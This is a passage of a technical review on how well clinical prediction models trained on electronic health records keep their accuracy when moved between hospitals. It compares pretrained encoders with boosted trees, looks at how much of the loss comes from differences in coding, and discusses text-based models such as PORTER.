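Pang and colleagues also mention other differences between Columbia and Stanford, including how densely each records its patients' care. Nobody has yet changed the mapping while keeping the model, patients and baseline fixed. That experiment would be straightforward at Columbia, which holds the same records in both forms. If the moved Mamba model lost about 0.02 on the standard codes instead of 0.055, the mapping would explain most of the difference between the two moves.

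## Three hospitals, with both kinds of model moved

The experiments in Toronto, Boston, New York and Pavia compared a moved encoder with task-specific models trained at the target hospital, and none also moved the task-specific models. Burkhart and colleagues moved both kinds in 2026, using 122,251 intensive-care stays from the University of Chicago (22,000), Northwestern Medicine in the same city (about 65,800) and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (34,495). They trained each kind of model at each hospital and tested every model at all three, which gives three tests at the training hospital and six transfers for each kind.

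The models read the first 24 hours of a stay and predict twelve later outcomes: death in hospital, three treatments, five abnormal laboratory results and three abnormal vital signs. For each outcome other than death, the team left out patients who already had it on the first day. They trained on 70 per cent of the stays and tested on 20 per cent. At the two Chicago systems the test patients are the most recent ones, but in Boston the team had to draw them at random because the dates in the public records are disguised. Scores for models trained and tested in Boston therefore don't include any drop in performance from testing on later patients.

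The pretrained model is a transformer with 76.9 million parameters that learns to predict the next event and outputs a representation of 1,024 numbers. One version made a single pass over the training data, and another made five passes and also received the time elapsed between events. Logistic regression heads predicted risks from the representations. The task-specific models were boosted trees on counts of each token and a logistic regression on yes/no indicators of each token.

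| Model | AUROC at home | AUROC elsewhere | Transfer penalty | AUROC after training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 | 0.776 |
| Boosted trees | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 | 0.795 |
| Pretrained model, one pass | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.019 | 0.800 |
| Pretrained model, five passes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 | 0.816 |

The one-pass version has the smallest penalty, but the five-pass version is the better model to move because it scored higher in all six transfers. Burkhart and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes representations much more portable, but this follows only if the heads were moved along with the encoder, as the trees were.

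### Who fitted the heads

The trees and the logistic regression must have moved unchanged, because refitting them at the target would have produced the local model. The paper is less clear about whether the heads were refitted. A caption describes the classifiers as "learned on each respective training set" from the representations of a given model, which most naturally means that each hospital fitted its own heads on whatever encoder it received. But Burkhart and colleagues list "lightweight adaptation at the target institution" among their ideas for future work, which would be odd if they had already fitted new heads there.

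The group's software suggests that the heads were fitted locally, at each hospital. The group trains its encoders with a package called Cotorra, whose *Transfer learning* guide gives a recipe for this kind of experiment, using three public intensive-care databases as the example. The user trains an encoder on one database, computes representations for the patients in the others, and then fits a new classifier in each of those. The code printed in Cotorra's *Scoring* documentation loads the representations of one hospital's training and test patients, fits a classifier on the training patients, predicts for the test patients and saves only the predictions. It has no option for loading a classifier fitted elsewhere. One of its settings, a logistic regression whose penalty is chosen by cross-validated AUROC, matches the heads in the paper. Cocoa, the companion tool that prepares the records,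 also has to supply training patients from any dataset on which the user wants predictions from representations.

The scores also suggest that the heads in the 2026 study may have learned from Chicago's patients. Between Boston and Chicago, the five-pass model's AUROC for ventilation fell by only 0.044 (0.837 to 0.793), while the trees' fell by 0.143. In the 2025 study by Burkhart and colleagues, which did move the heads, the AUROC fell by 0.243 between the same cities. The two cohorts differ, since the earlier one included ordinary ward patients, whose long Chicago records resembled intensive care in Boston. But ventilation depends so much on local practice that a drop of only 0.044 would be surprising if the heads had not learned from Chicago's patients.

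Every hospital probably fitted its own heads, but the evidence is not conclusive. The guide describes the package in general, not the run behind the published table, and the paper does not settle the question.

### Two comparisons from one set of scores

If the heads did move, neither model learned from the target hospital's patients, and the fair comparison is between 0.785 for the pretrained model and 0.715 for the trees. The pretrained model led in all six transfers, by 0.049 to 0.096. The confidence intervals around the individual scores extend only about 0.01 to 0.02 on either side, so these leads are too large to be noise. In that case, they would be the best available evidence that pretraining protects a model's performance when it is moved unchanged.

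If each hospital fitted its own heads, the moved encoder should be compared with trees trained on the same local labels. Those trees averaged 0.793. The encoder averaged 0.008 lower and did better in only one of the six transfers (Chicago to Northwestern, 0.796 against 0.793). Differences this small could be noise. The trees also had higher average precision, 0.345 against 0.315.

In that case, the penalties of 0.025 and 0.079 measure different things. The pretrained model's penalty is what a hospital loses by importing an encoder instead of pretraining its own, when it has local labels either way. The trees' penalty also includes the effect of having no local labels. A matching test would have partly refitted the trees on local patients, as Londschien and colleagues did.

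With local heads, the results also fit the pattern from Toronto and Columbia. An encoder pretrained at the target hospital scored 0.017 higher than local trees, and replacing it with one from another hospital lowered the score by 0.025. The gain was larger than the loss in Toronto, but not at Columbia. Pretraining may have helped less than in Toronto because Chicago, Northwestern and Boston each had between 15,400 and 46,000 training stays, which is plenty for boosted trees.

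### Outcome by outcome

The table lists the outcomes from most to least common. Each AUROC for the local trees is an average over the three hospitals, and each AUROC for a moved model is an average over the six transfers.

| Outcome after the first day | Share of patients | Trees trained locally | Trees moved | Pretrained model moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 28.0% | 0.853 | 0.743 | 0.814 |
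| Low blood pressure | 17.4% | 0.794 | 0.704 | 0.783 |
| High blood pressure | 16.5% | 0.760 | 0.676 | 0.750 |
| Fast heart rate | 11.9% | 0.756 | 0.701 | 0.751 |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 9.4% | 0.830 | 0.736 | 0.804 |
| Anaemia | 9.3% | 0.843 | 0.781 | 0.806 |
| Death in hospital | 8.1% | 0.922 | 0.856 | 0.885 |
| Continuous dialysis | 2.4% | 0.890 | 0.849 | 0.872 |
| High potassium | 1.5% | 0.699 | 0.649 | 0.751 |
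| High sodium | 0.9% | 0.836 | 0.724 | 0.828 |
| Low potassium | 0.6% | 0.653 | 0.566 | 0.667 |
| Low sodium | 0.2% | 0.685 | 0.591 | 0.714 |

The moved pretrained model beat the moved trees on all twelve outcomes, by as little as 0.023 for dialysis and by 0.10 or more for the four rare laboratory results. It lost to local trees on all eight outcomes that affected more than 2 per cent of patients, but beat them on three of the four rarer ones. Guo and colleagues likewise found in Toronto and Boston that the frozen encoder was most useful for outcomes with few cases. But the results for rare outcomes are noisy. Local trees predicted low sodium with an AUROC of 0.813 at the University of Chicago and 0.592 at Northwestern, and a test set of 4,400 Chicago stays would contain only about nine patients with low sodium at the average rate.

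The trees lost 0.066 on death and 0.110 on ventilation when moved, whereas the pretrained model lost 0.018 and 0.022 compared with its own home scores. The trees' loss on death is surprising because Epic's mortality model for intensive care lost almost nothing in outside tests. Most of the trees' loss on death comes from transfers into Boston. Trees from the University of Chicago scored 0.918 at home and 0.810 in Boston, and trees from Northwestern fell from 0.949 to 0.808. Boston's own trees scored 0.898 on the same patients. In the other direction, Boston's trees scored 0.887 at the University of Chicago and 0.899 at Northwestern.

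Local trees also had the best average precision for predicting death, at 0.634 against 0.513 for the moved pretrained model. This gap is much wider than the gap in AUROC. Even an encoder pretrained at the target hospital reached only 0.552. A hospital that has labels and wants a short list of the patients most likely to die would do better with its own trees.

Burkhart and colleagues report how well the models rank patients but not how well the models are calibrated. The trees' predicted risks may have been much less accurate than you would expect from their AUROCs, especially for outcomes whose frequency differs between the hospitals.

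### Why the trees lost so much

The trees may have lost so much because they are a fragile kind of task-specific model. They count every token recorded in the first day, and Chicago's records are much denser than Boston's.

If this were the whole story, the logistic regression should have suffered less, because its yes/no inputs ignore repeated entries. It lost almost exactly as much (0.077 against 0.079). But yes/no inputs do not remove the effect of dense recording here, because each measurement takes up ten columns, one for each tenth of its range. A patient tested more often will fall into more of the ten. If a patient has n results and each is equally likely to land in any tenth, the expected number of columns with a "yes" is

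10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

A patient with four results a day would fill 3.4 columns on average. At Chicago's recording rate, 1.84 times Boston's, the same patient would have about 7.4 results and fill 5.4 columns. Results from one patient cluster together, so the true difference is smaller, but the logistic regression's inputs still include extremes more often where staff test more often. Its similar loss is therefore compatible with recording density as the explanation.

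If recording density matters, models should lose the least performance when moved between hospitals that record at similar rates. The three pairs of hospitals allow a rough check of this. For each pair, the table gives the ratio of first-day token counts and the average drop in performance across both directions, compared with a model of the same kind trained at the target hospital.

| Pair | Ratio of token counts | Trees | Logistic regression | Pretrained model |
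|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago and Northwestern | 1.21 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Northwestern and Boston | 1.51 | 0.076 | 0.079 | 0.028 |
| University of Chicago and Boston | 1.84 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.029 |

Both task-specific models lost more as the ratio grew, and the pretrained model's loss rose less. Three pairs are too few to separate the effect of density from that of other differences that vary with it. The hospitals in the first pair are in the same city and their records cover the same years, 2018 to 2024, while the Boston records go back to 2008. The trees lost 0.064 even on the closest pair, so a difference in density can't easily account for the whole loss.

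A better task-specific baseline would use inputs that depend less on how often staff record things, such as the latest or worst value of each test, or each token's share of the record instead of its count. The intensive-care models of Johnson and colleagues used 82 chosen variables of this kind and lost little performance on average across American hospitals. Burkhart and colleagues did not move a model like this to new hospitals, so their study can show that a pretrained model is more portable than tree models using raw counts, but not more portable than task-specific models in general.

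Pretraining may also have given the pretrained model an advantage on these outcomes. The team inserted a special token into each record at the first occurrence of each outcome except death, which already had a discharge code. In learning to predict the next event, the model therefore also learned to predict the study's own outcomes, using definitions shared by all three hospitals. An encoder might do less well on an outcome without such a token.

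### A model with no heads to refit

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of the heads in *TWICE*. They trained a transformer of similar size (79 million parameters) on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. To predict an outcome, they have the model continue a patient's record 50 times and count how often the outcome occurs. If a patient develops low blood pressure within a day in 15 of the 50 simulated futures, the predicted risk is 30 per cent. The method needs no labelled cases at either the source or the target hospital.

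The supervised comparison model was also stronger than trees on raw counts. Lyu and colleagues tried 144 configurations of supervised models, and the best one summarised events over several time windows and passed the summaries to boosted trees. On the health system's own held-out patients, TWICE and this model scored nearly the same, 0.836 and 0.834 averaged over 19 outcomes. TWICE did better on events that change care within a day and worse on death, as the pretrained model did in the three-hospital study.

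The team then applied TWICE without retraining to 5,000 stays from the Boston database and 5,000 from the American eICU database. TWICE matched the supervised model in Boston and outperformed it on eICU. This result is more modest than the 0.070 lead over raw counts, which fits the suspicion that part of that lead came from a weak baseline. It also suggests that pretraining helps most when the new data differ more from the training data. Mass General Brigham and the Boston hospital are in the same state, and the team chose Boston stays from 2017 or later to match the training years. The eICU stays date from 2014 and 2015 and come from 133 hospitals.

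Moving either model without labels still required careful preparation of the target hospitals' codes. Lyu and colleagues mapped bedside measurements, laboratory results and drug orders to the codes used at Mass General Brigham, but left out diagnoses, procedure orders and imaging orders. They also dropped two of the 19 outcomes from the outside tests because neither database had any positive cases after the mapping. One was new continuous dialysis, which those hospitals certainly perform.

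### Training on all three hospitals

An encoder trained on several hospitals might transfer better because its training data reflect more than one set of local routines. Burkhart and colleagues tested part of this idea by pooling the training stays from all three hospitals, a total of 214 million tokens. The five-pass model improved from 0.810 to 0.816 on average, with gains of 0.004 at the University of Chicago, 0.009 at Northwestern and 0.003 in Boston. The trees gained 0.002, and the logistic regression gained 0.012 but remained the weakest.

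These gains are small considering that pooling gave the University of Chicago more than three and a half times its own number of tokens. The pooled training set also includes the hospital where the team tested the model, so the result measures how much outside records add to a hospital's own, not how well a pooled model works at a new hospital.

Privacy concerns usually prevent hospitals from pooling records, so the team also tried federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the model's weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. Five to ten rounds gave most of the benefit. Simple averaging scored 0.011 to 0.024 below the pooled model with one pass of training, and about the same as or slightly below a model trained on all the local data. A more complex way of combining the weights did far worse,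 by 0.132 to 0.168.

### The point at which local training catches up

A new hospital can usefully compare a model trained at other hospitals with one trained on the few patients it has so far. Burkhart and colleagues trained a federated encoder on two of the hospitals and compared it at the third with encoders pretrained from scratch on increasingly large samples of that hospital's stays. The federated encoder generally did better than local encoders pretrained on the smallest samples. The local encoders became competitive after roughly 3,000 stays, though this number varied between hospitals and was sometimes higher for average precision.

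The figure is close to what Londschien and colleagues found for boosted trees, which needed about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients to match trees trained elsewhere. The University of Chicago contributed 22,000 stays over seven years, a little over 3,000 a year. A hospital of that size would therefore pass the break-even point in about a year, and one the size of Northwestern in about four months.

The estimate is rough because the test used a pretrained local model instead of boosted trees. With complete local data, the trees scored higher than the one-pass pretrained model (0.793 against 0.787), and pretraining from scratch makes poor use of a few hundred stays, so a hospital that trained trees might catch up sooner.

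The outside model's score is also the same at every local sample size. If its heads were fitted at the target hospital, they must have learned from the full local training set of 15,400 stays or more, which a hospital with 500 stays would not have. Its scores would then overstate its performance at small sample sizes, and the true break-even point would be lower. If the heads came from the other two hospitals, the comparison is fair for a hospital with no labels, and 3,000 stays is a reasonable guide to how long it should rely on someone else's model.

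## Experiments that isolate the effect of coding

Patients, clinical practice and codes all change when a model moves to another hospital, so a single move can't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from each. A few researchers have changed the codes while keeping the patients or the hospital the same.

### One hospital changes its record system

In 2008, the intensive care units at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston replaced their bedside record software, CareVue, with MetaVision. The hospital stayed the same, but its measurements got new identifiers. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. After the switch, a model's column for item 211 would have been empty, as if nobody had measured the patient's heart rate.

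Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, treated the switch as a natural experiment. They had access to the true admission years, which the public version of the data omits. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained models on all earlier years and used the first 24 hours of each stay to predict which patients would die in intensive care. Some models received 181 laboratory tests and vital signs under their original identifiers. Others received the same data after experts had grouped the items by hand into 68 clinical concepts, so that items 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate. The table shows the largest drop in AUROC between the first test year and any later one.

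| Model | Original identifiers | Grouped by concept |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network, built to handle missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Models using the original identifiers lost accuracy sharply in 2008, and most were slow to recover even as MetaVision records entered their training data. Only GRU-D began to improve, after about two years.

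Automated alternatives did not match the expert groups. Statistically compressing the items into 68 combinations gave worse results than leaving them uncompressed. Grouping items automatically, by matching their names to a medical dictionary, somewhat helped logistic regression and GRU-D but not the other two models.

For the random forest, grouping removed about four-fifths of the worst drop. The remaining 0.06 includes the effects of any real change in patients and care, and of any flaws in the grouping. New software may also have changed what nurses chart, and grouping can't correct for that.

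The 68 groups fit only this database, so another hospital would need its own groups. The 2022 Boston experiments avoided this problem by using only one system's records, but hospitals that want to share models can't do that.

### Mapping codes to broader groups

Kiser, Eilbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability With Electronic Health Record*, tested a more general version of the same remedy. They trained task-specific models on diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests at University of Utah Health to detect infections in the 30 days after surgery, then ran them unchanged on 15,434 operations at Intermountain Healthcare.

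About 45 per cent of the 9,559 codes in the Utah data never appeared at Intermountain, because the two systems can code the same condition differently. Urinary tract infection, for example, has 87 diagnosis codes, of which Utah alone used 10, Intermountain alone used 5, and both used 11. Kiser and colleagues replaced such codes with the broader groups that standard dictionaries assign them to, which left 805 inputs, all present at both systems.

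| Infection | Single codes: Utah | Single codes: Intermountain | Grouped codes: Utah | Grouped codes: Intermountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical site | 0.906 | 0.763 | 0.904 | 0.833 |
| Pneumonia | 0.953 | 0.683 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| Sepsis | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.948 | 0.883 |
| Urinary tract | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

Grouping codes reduced the average transfer penalty from 0.125 to 0.041. Much of that reduction comes from pneumonia, which had only 44 cases in Utah. Without pneumonia, the average penalty falls from 0.076 to 0.048. For sepsis, the penalty shrank only because the grouped model did worse in Utah. At Intermountain, the grouped model scored slightly below the model that used single codes.

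Surgical site infection had the most cases, so its results are the most reliable evidence of how grouping helps. Deleting every code that Intermountain didn't use cut the penalty by 0.035, while grouping cut it by 0.072. So about half the benefit came from no longer relying on missing codes, and the rest from combining codes that the two systems used differently for the same condition. Grouping only the drugs or only the diagnoses cut the penalty by about 0.05, and grouping only the laboratory tests cut it by 0.012.

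Grouping codes did not make the models' yes-or-no decisions portable. Kiser and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines the share of infections a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. For sepsis, the F1 score of the model using single codes fell from 0.469 in Utah to 0.050 at Intermountain, about what it would score by raising an alarm for every patient. The model using grouped codes reached only 0.092 at Intermountain, although its AUROC there was still 0.883 and sepsis was almost equally common at the two systems.

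A hospital that adopts a pretrained model with a fixed vocabulary can automate the mapping of its own codes to that vocabulary. Nicora and colleagues did this in Pavia by searching for equivalent or broader codes. The search takes little manual work once a hospital's records are in OMOP, but it can't map a drug that has no close relative in the vocabulary. They evaluated the Stanford encoder only on the mapped records, so the study doesn't show how much the mapping improved accuracy.

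Storing two hospitals' records in OMOP does not ensure that a model trained at one has tokens for the events recorded at the other. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained encoders on records from SickKids in Toronto and ran them on the Boston data. Both hospitals' records were in OMOP, but the Toronto vocabulary lacked tokens for 69.8 per cent of Boston events.

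### How PORTER represents an event

Several of the same researchers then built PORTER, which has no fixed list of input codes. It processes an event, such as the potassium result of 5.8, in three steps.

1. A text encoder turns the event's written description into a list of numbers. The encoder, BioLORD, is a small language model that other researchers had trained to place medical terms with similar meanings close together. LOINC's two potassium codes have names that differ only in the specimen ("serum or plasma" or "blood"), so their lists should be similar. Guo and colleagues keep BioLORD frozen and run it only once for each distinct description.

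2. A separate small network handles the value. It receives the result's position within the laboratory's normal range, where 0 is the lower limit and 1 the upper. With a range of 3.5 to 5.0, a potassium of 5.8 becomes (5.8 − 3.5)/1.5, or about 1.5. From this, the network computes two further lists, γ and β, which adjust the description: event = (1 + γ) × description + β.

3. A transformer with 116 million parameters processes the events in order, using the patient's age in days to tell how far apart they are. It learned by next-event prediction from the records of 2.1 million SickKids patients.

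The second step also removes some problems with units. A haemoglobin of 68 g/L with a normal range of 120 to 160 and one of 6.8 g/dL with a range of 12 to 16 both become −1.3. If a hospital doesn't supply normal ranges, PORTER uses the logarithm of the raw number instead, and the two values differ again.

PORTER is pretrained to predict the next event from a fixed list of Toronto tokens. The researchers discard the output layer after pretraining, so the list doesn't limit which events the model can process at another hospital.

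### The same patients under different names

To isolate the effect of naming, Guo and colleagues described the same SickKids records in two ways. They trained PORTER on the standard OMOP names, then rewrote every event for the test using the names in the hospital's own data warehouse. The patients, times, values and outcomes stayed the same, but the two sets of descriptions shared only two entries. The researchers then fitted new heads on labelled admissions described with the hospital's names.

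Across 74 outcomes, PORTER's average AUROC was 0.884 with the standard names and 0.848 with the hospital's names. A conventional model pretrained directly on the hospital's names reached 0.873. The gap of 0.025 between PORTER and the conventional model can't come from patients or practice, because neither changed. PORTER kept 93 per cent of the conventional model's margin over guessing, which scores 0.5. Guo and colleagues report 97.1 per cent, but that is the ratio of the two AUROCs, which overstates PORTER's performance because it includes the 0.5 that guessing would score.

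The Aalto University thesis *Efficient contextual embeddings to improve the transferability of disease trajectory projections* describes a related test on Delphi, a transformer that predicts future diseases. When Delphi used text-based representations of the codes, replacing codes with synonyms from other dictionaries had little effect on its performance.

### Toronto to Boston, with random vectors as a control

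Guo and colleagues also moved PORTER to the Boston data, which come from adults at a different hospital. They compared it with a conventional model that had the same transformer but a fixed vocabulary, so it dropped 69 per cent of Boston events. The table also includes versions of PORTER with one part removed or replaced. Each figure is an average over 74 outcomes in Toronto or 36 in Boston, again with heads fitted on the data in that column.

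| Model | Toronto, standard names | Toronto, hospital's names | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTER | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| PORTER with random vectors for descriptions | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| PORTER without values | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.804 |
| PORTER with values written into the description | 0.880 | 0.839 | 0.801 |
| Fixed vocabulary, pretrained in Toronto on standard names | 0.884 | could not run | 0.810 |
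| Fixed vocabulary, pretrained on the records in that column | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.848 |

PORTER beat the fixed-vocabulary model on 31 of the 36 Boston outcomes, but by only 0.013 on average. The moved fixed-vocabulary model trailed one pretrained in Boston by 0.038, about three times as much.

The most informative control gives each distinct description its own random vector, or list of numbers, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are as unrelated as "heart attack" and "broken wrist". The transformer can still learn from these vectors because the same description always gets the same one. In Toronto, this version scored almost as well as PORTER. In Boston, it scored 0.812, slightly above the fixed-vocabulary model, although only 1,153 of the 36,524 Boston descriptions also occurred in Toronto. Those 1,153 probably include many common tests, so the model may have recognised a larger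 share of the events than of the descriptions.

That explanation can't work for the renamed Toronto records, where almost no descriptions matched and the transformer received essentially meaningless lists for nearly every event. The heads still reached 0.780, a lead over guessing three-quarters as large as the reference model's. Some of this performance may come from the values, which still show how abnormal a result is, and from the patient's age and the length of the record. The frozen transformer also scrambles its inputs consistently, so a head trained on thousands of labelled cases can learn which scrambled patterns go with which outcomes.

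A locally fitted head therefore recovers much of the accuracy regardless of what the encoder has learned about the meaning of events. An AUROC of 0.81 at a new hospital is weak evidence that medical knowledge has transferred if the head was trained on that hospital's patients. The same applies to the 0.785 in the three-hospital exchange if those heads were also fitted locally.

Language knowledge matters more when changed names are the only obstacle. Replacing random vectors with BioLORD's raised the AUROC by 0.068 on the renamed records but by only 0.011 in Boston. The values mattered more in Boston, where removing them lowered the AUROC by 0.019. Writing values into the descriptions as text did not help there (0.801), probably because text encoders represent the size of a number poorly. In PORTER, as a test's value rose through its usual range, its representation moved steadily away from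 that of a low value (median rank correlation 1.00). The text version did this less consistently (0.67).

A larger text encoder did not help much either. Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.840 on the renamed records, less than the much smaller BioLORD did, and 0.825 in Boston, about the same as BioLORD.

These results don't show what would happen at a hospital with no labels, but Guo and colleagues did measure how well the renaming preserved the distances between patients. The rank correlation between the distances under the two sets of names was 0.61 with BioLORD and 0.27 with random vectors, where 1 would mean their order was unchanged. A head fitted on the standard names would therefore probably lose a good deal of accuracy on the renamed records, even for the same patients.

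The Boston test also still required mapping, because PORTER used OMOP names there too. Guo and colleagues did not compare PORTER with boosted trees, so the study can't show whether a text-based encoder is a better choice for Boston than a local task-specific model.

### Other models that use text

PORTER's encoder is not trained on outcomes. In most other text-based models, the whole network is trained on labelled cases, which makes them closer to task-specific models. GenHPF, for example, writes each event as a line of text that includes the column names of the hospital's database, and trains a text encoder together with the part that predicts outcomes.

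*Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (Hur, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tested GenHPF and a related model, ReMed, on seven databases from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. A language model translated the Dutch and German words into English. Hur and colleagues compared these models with a network that used 48 clinical variables, which researchers had matched by hand across the databases. They note that converting records to OMOP requires clinicians, data managers and database engineers, and can introduce errors.

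| Training data | 48 hand-matched variables | GenHPF | ReMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One database at a time | 0.780 | 0.767 | 0.776 |
| All seven pooled | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.788 |

Pooling helped the text models and slightly hurt the model on matched variables. The best text model still scored only 0.008 higher than the best matched-variable model. The team trained every pooled model partly on data from the database used to test it, so these scores don't measure performance at a new hospital.

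Another experiment comes closer to that case. The team trained a model on one database, then fine-tuned it on 10 per cent of another's training data, about 1,900 to 7,900 stays for the six intensive-care databases. ReMed and the model on matched variables performed about equally well. Using text therefore saved the work of matching variables but did not improve accuracy for a hospital with a few thousand labelled stays.

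Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, tested tEHR, which turns the whole record into text for a general language model, Mistral-7B. The model continues its pretraining on unlabelled Boston records, then learns each outcome from labelled ones. For death in intensive care, tEHR reached an AUROC of 0.887. The AUROC fell to 0.772 when Gupta and colleagues replaced the text descriptions with new code tokens that had no prior meaning. Scrambling the descriptions within each patient's record also lowered performance.

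The drop of 0.115 overstates the value of names. A transformer built for codes and trained on the same Boston records reached 0.866, so Mistral seems to be poor at learning thousands of new tokens. The gain from text over that transformer was 0.021. PORTER's random-vector version also lost only 0.005 in Toronto, where the names had not changed. An encoder trained at length on one hospital's records can evidently learn what most codes mean without their names.

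Gupta and colleagues tested the frozen Stanford encoder, CLMBR-T-base, in Boston after mapping 79.4 per cent of the events to its vocabulary. They did not move tEHR to another hospital. With a local head, CLMBR-T-base averaged 0.777 over four outcomes, against 0.785 for local boosted trees, and each model scored higher on two outcomes. All four outcomes had thousands of training cases, so the result fits the Toronto pattern, in which trees catch up with the encoder when there are many labels.

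Text has a clearer advantage when no mapping between code vocabularies exists. Gupta and colleagues also used a British primary-care database with more than 241,000 distinct codes. They found no mapping to the Stanford vocabulary, so they could not run CLMBR-T-base. tEHR ran on the code descriptions and gave the best results of the models they tried, but it takes about 300 milliseconds per patient, compared with 4 for CLMBR-T-base.

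*Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* uses a language model to turn a whole written record into a patient representation, and this method needs no training on patient records. Guo and colleagues tested a version of it on the Toronto patients. It averaged 0.863, compared with 0.884 for PORTER, and needed 329 times as much computing over all 74 outcomes because it had to process each record again for every outcome.

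### What remains when the codes match

The three experiments that compare results with and without a remedy give very different estimates of how much of the loss comes from coding.

| Experiment | Loss without the remedy | Loss with the remedy | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New record system in Boston, random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 | 79% |
| Utah to Intermountain, average of four infections | 0.125 | 0.041 | 67% |
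| Toronto to Boston, compared with a model pretrained in Boston | 0.038 | 0.025 | 34% |

The share falls partly because the experiments differ in more than their codes. In the first, the hospital stayed the same, so little besides coding could reduce accuracy. In the last, local heads had already recovered much of the lost accuracy, leaving less for PORTER's text encoder to recover. The last row also doesn't prove that patients and practice caused the remaining loss of 0.025, since PORTER also scored 0.025 below a model trained on the new names when only the names changed.

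Differences in practice matter even when the codes match. All the hospitals in the three-hospital exchange used the CLIF format, but boosted trees still lost 0.079. Among the Toronto encoders, Guo and colleagues found that recording each step of a laboratory test (order, collection and result) raised the average AUROC by 0.007 at SickKids. In Boston, whose data lacked those steps, pretraining with them gave no benefit. Encoding time by the patient's age also helped in Toronto but not significantly in Boston, probably because the encoder was trained on children.

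One test on free text, which has no codes to match, suggests that the remaining loss can be small. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, researchers fine-tuned Lang1, a clinical language model, to predict readmission using patients from either New York or Boston, then tested both versions in Boston. The New York version's AUROC was only 0.012 lower. For Llama, a general language model, the New York version's AUROC was 0.025 higher, probably because New York had more labelled cases. The test covered only one outcome, and doctors' notes at two large American hospitals may be more alike than the hospitals' databases.

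Text-based representations of codes don't remove the need to recalibrate predicted risks either. In *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries*, Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026) trained a model called GRASP on British volunteers, using a language model's representation of each code, and tested it on patients in Finland and New York. The representations helped the model transfer, but a summary of the study, *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*, lists the need to recalibrate the model for each new population as a limitation.
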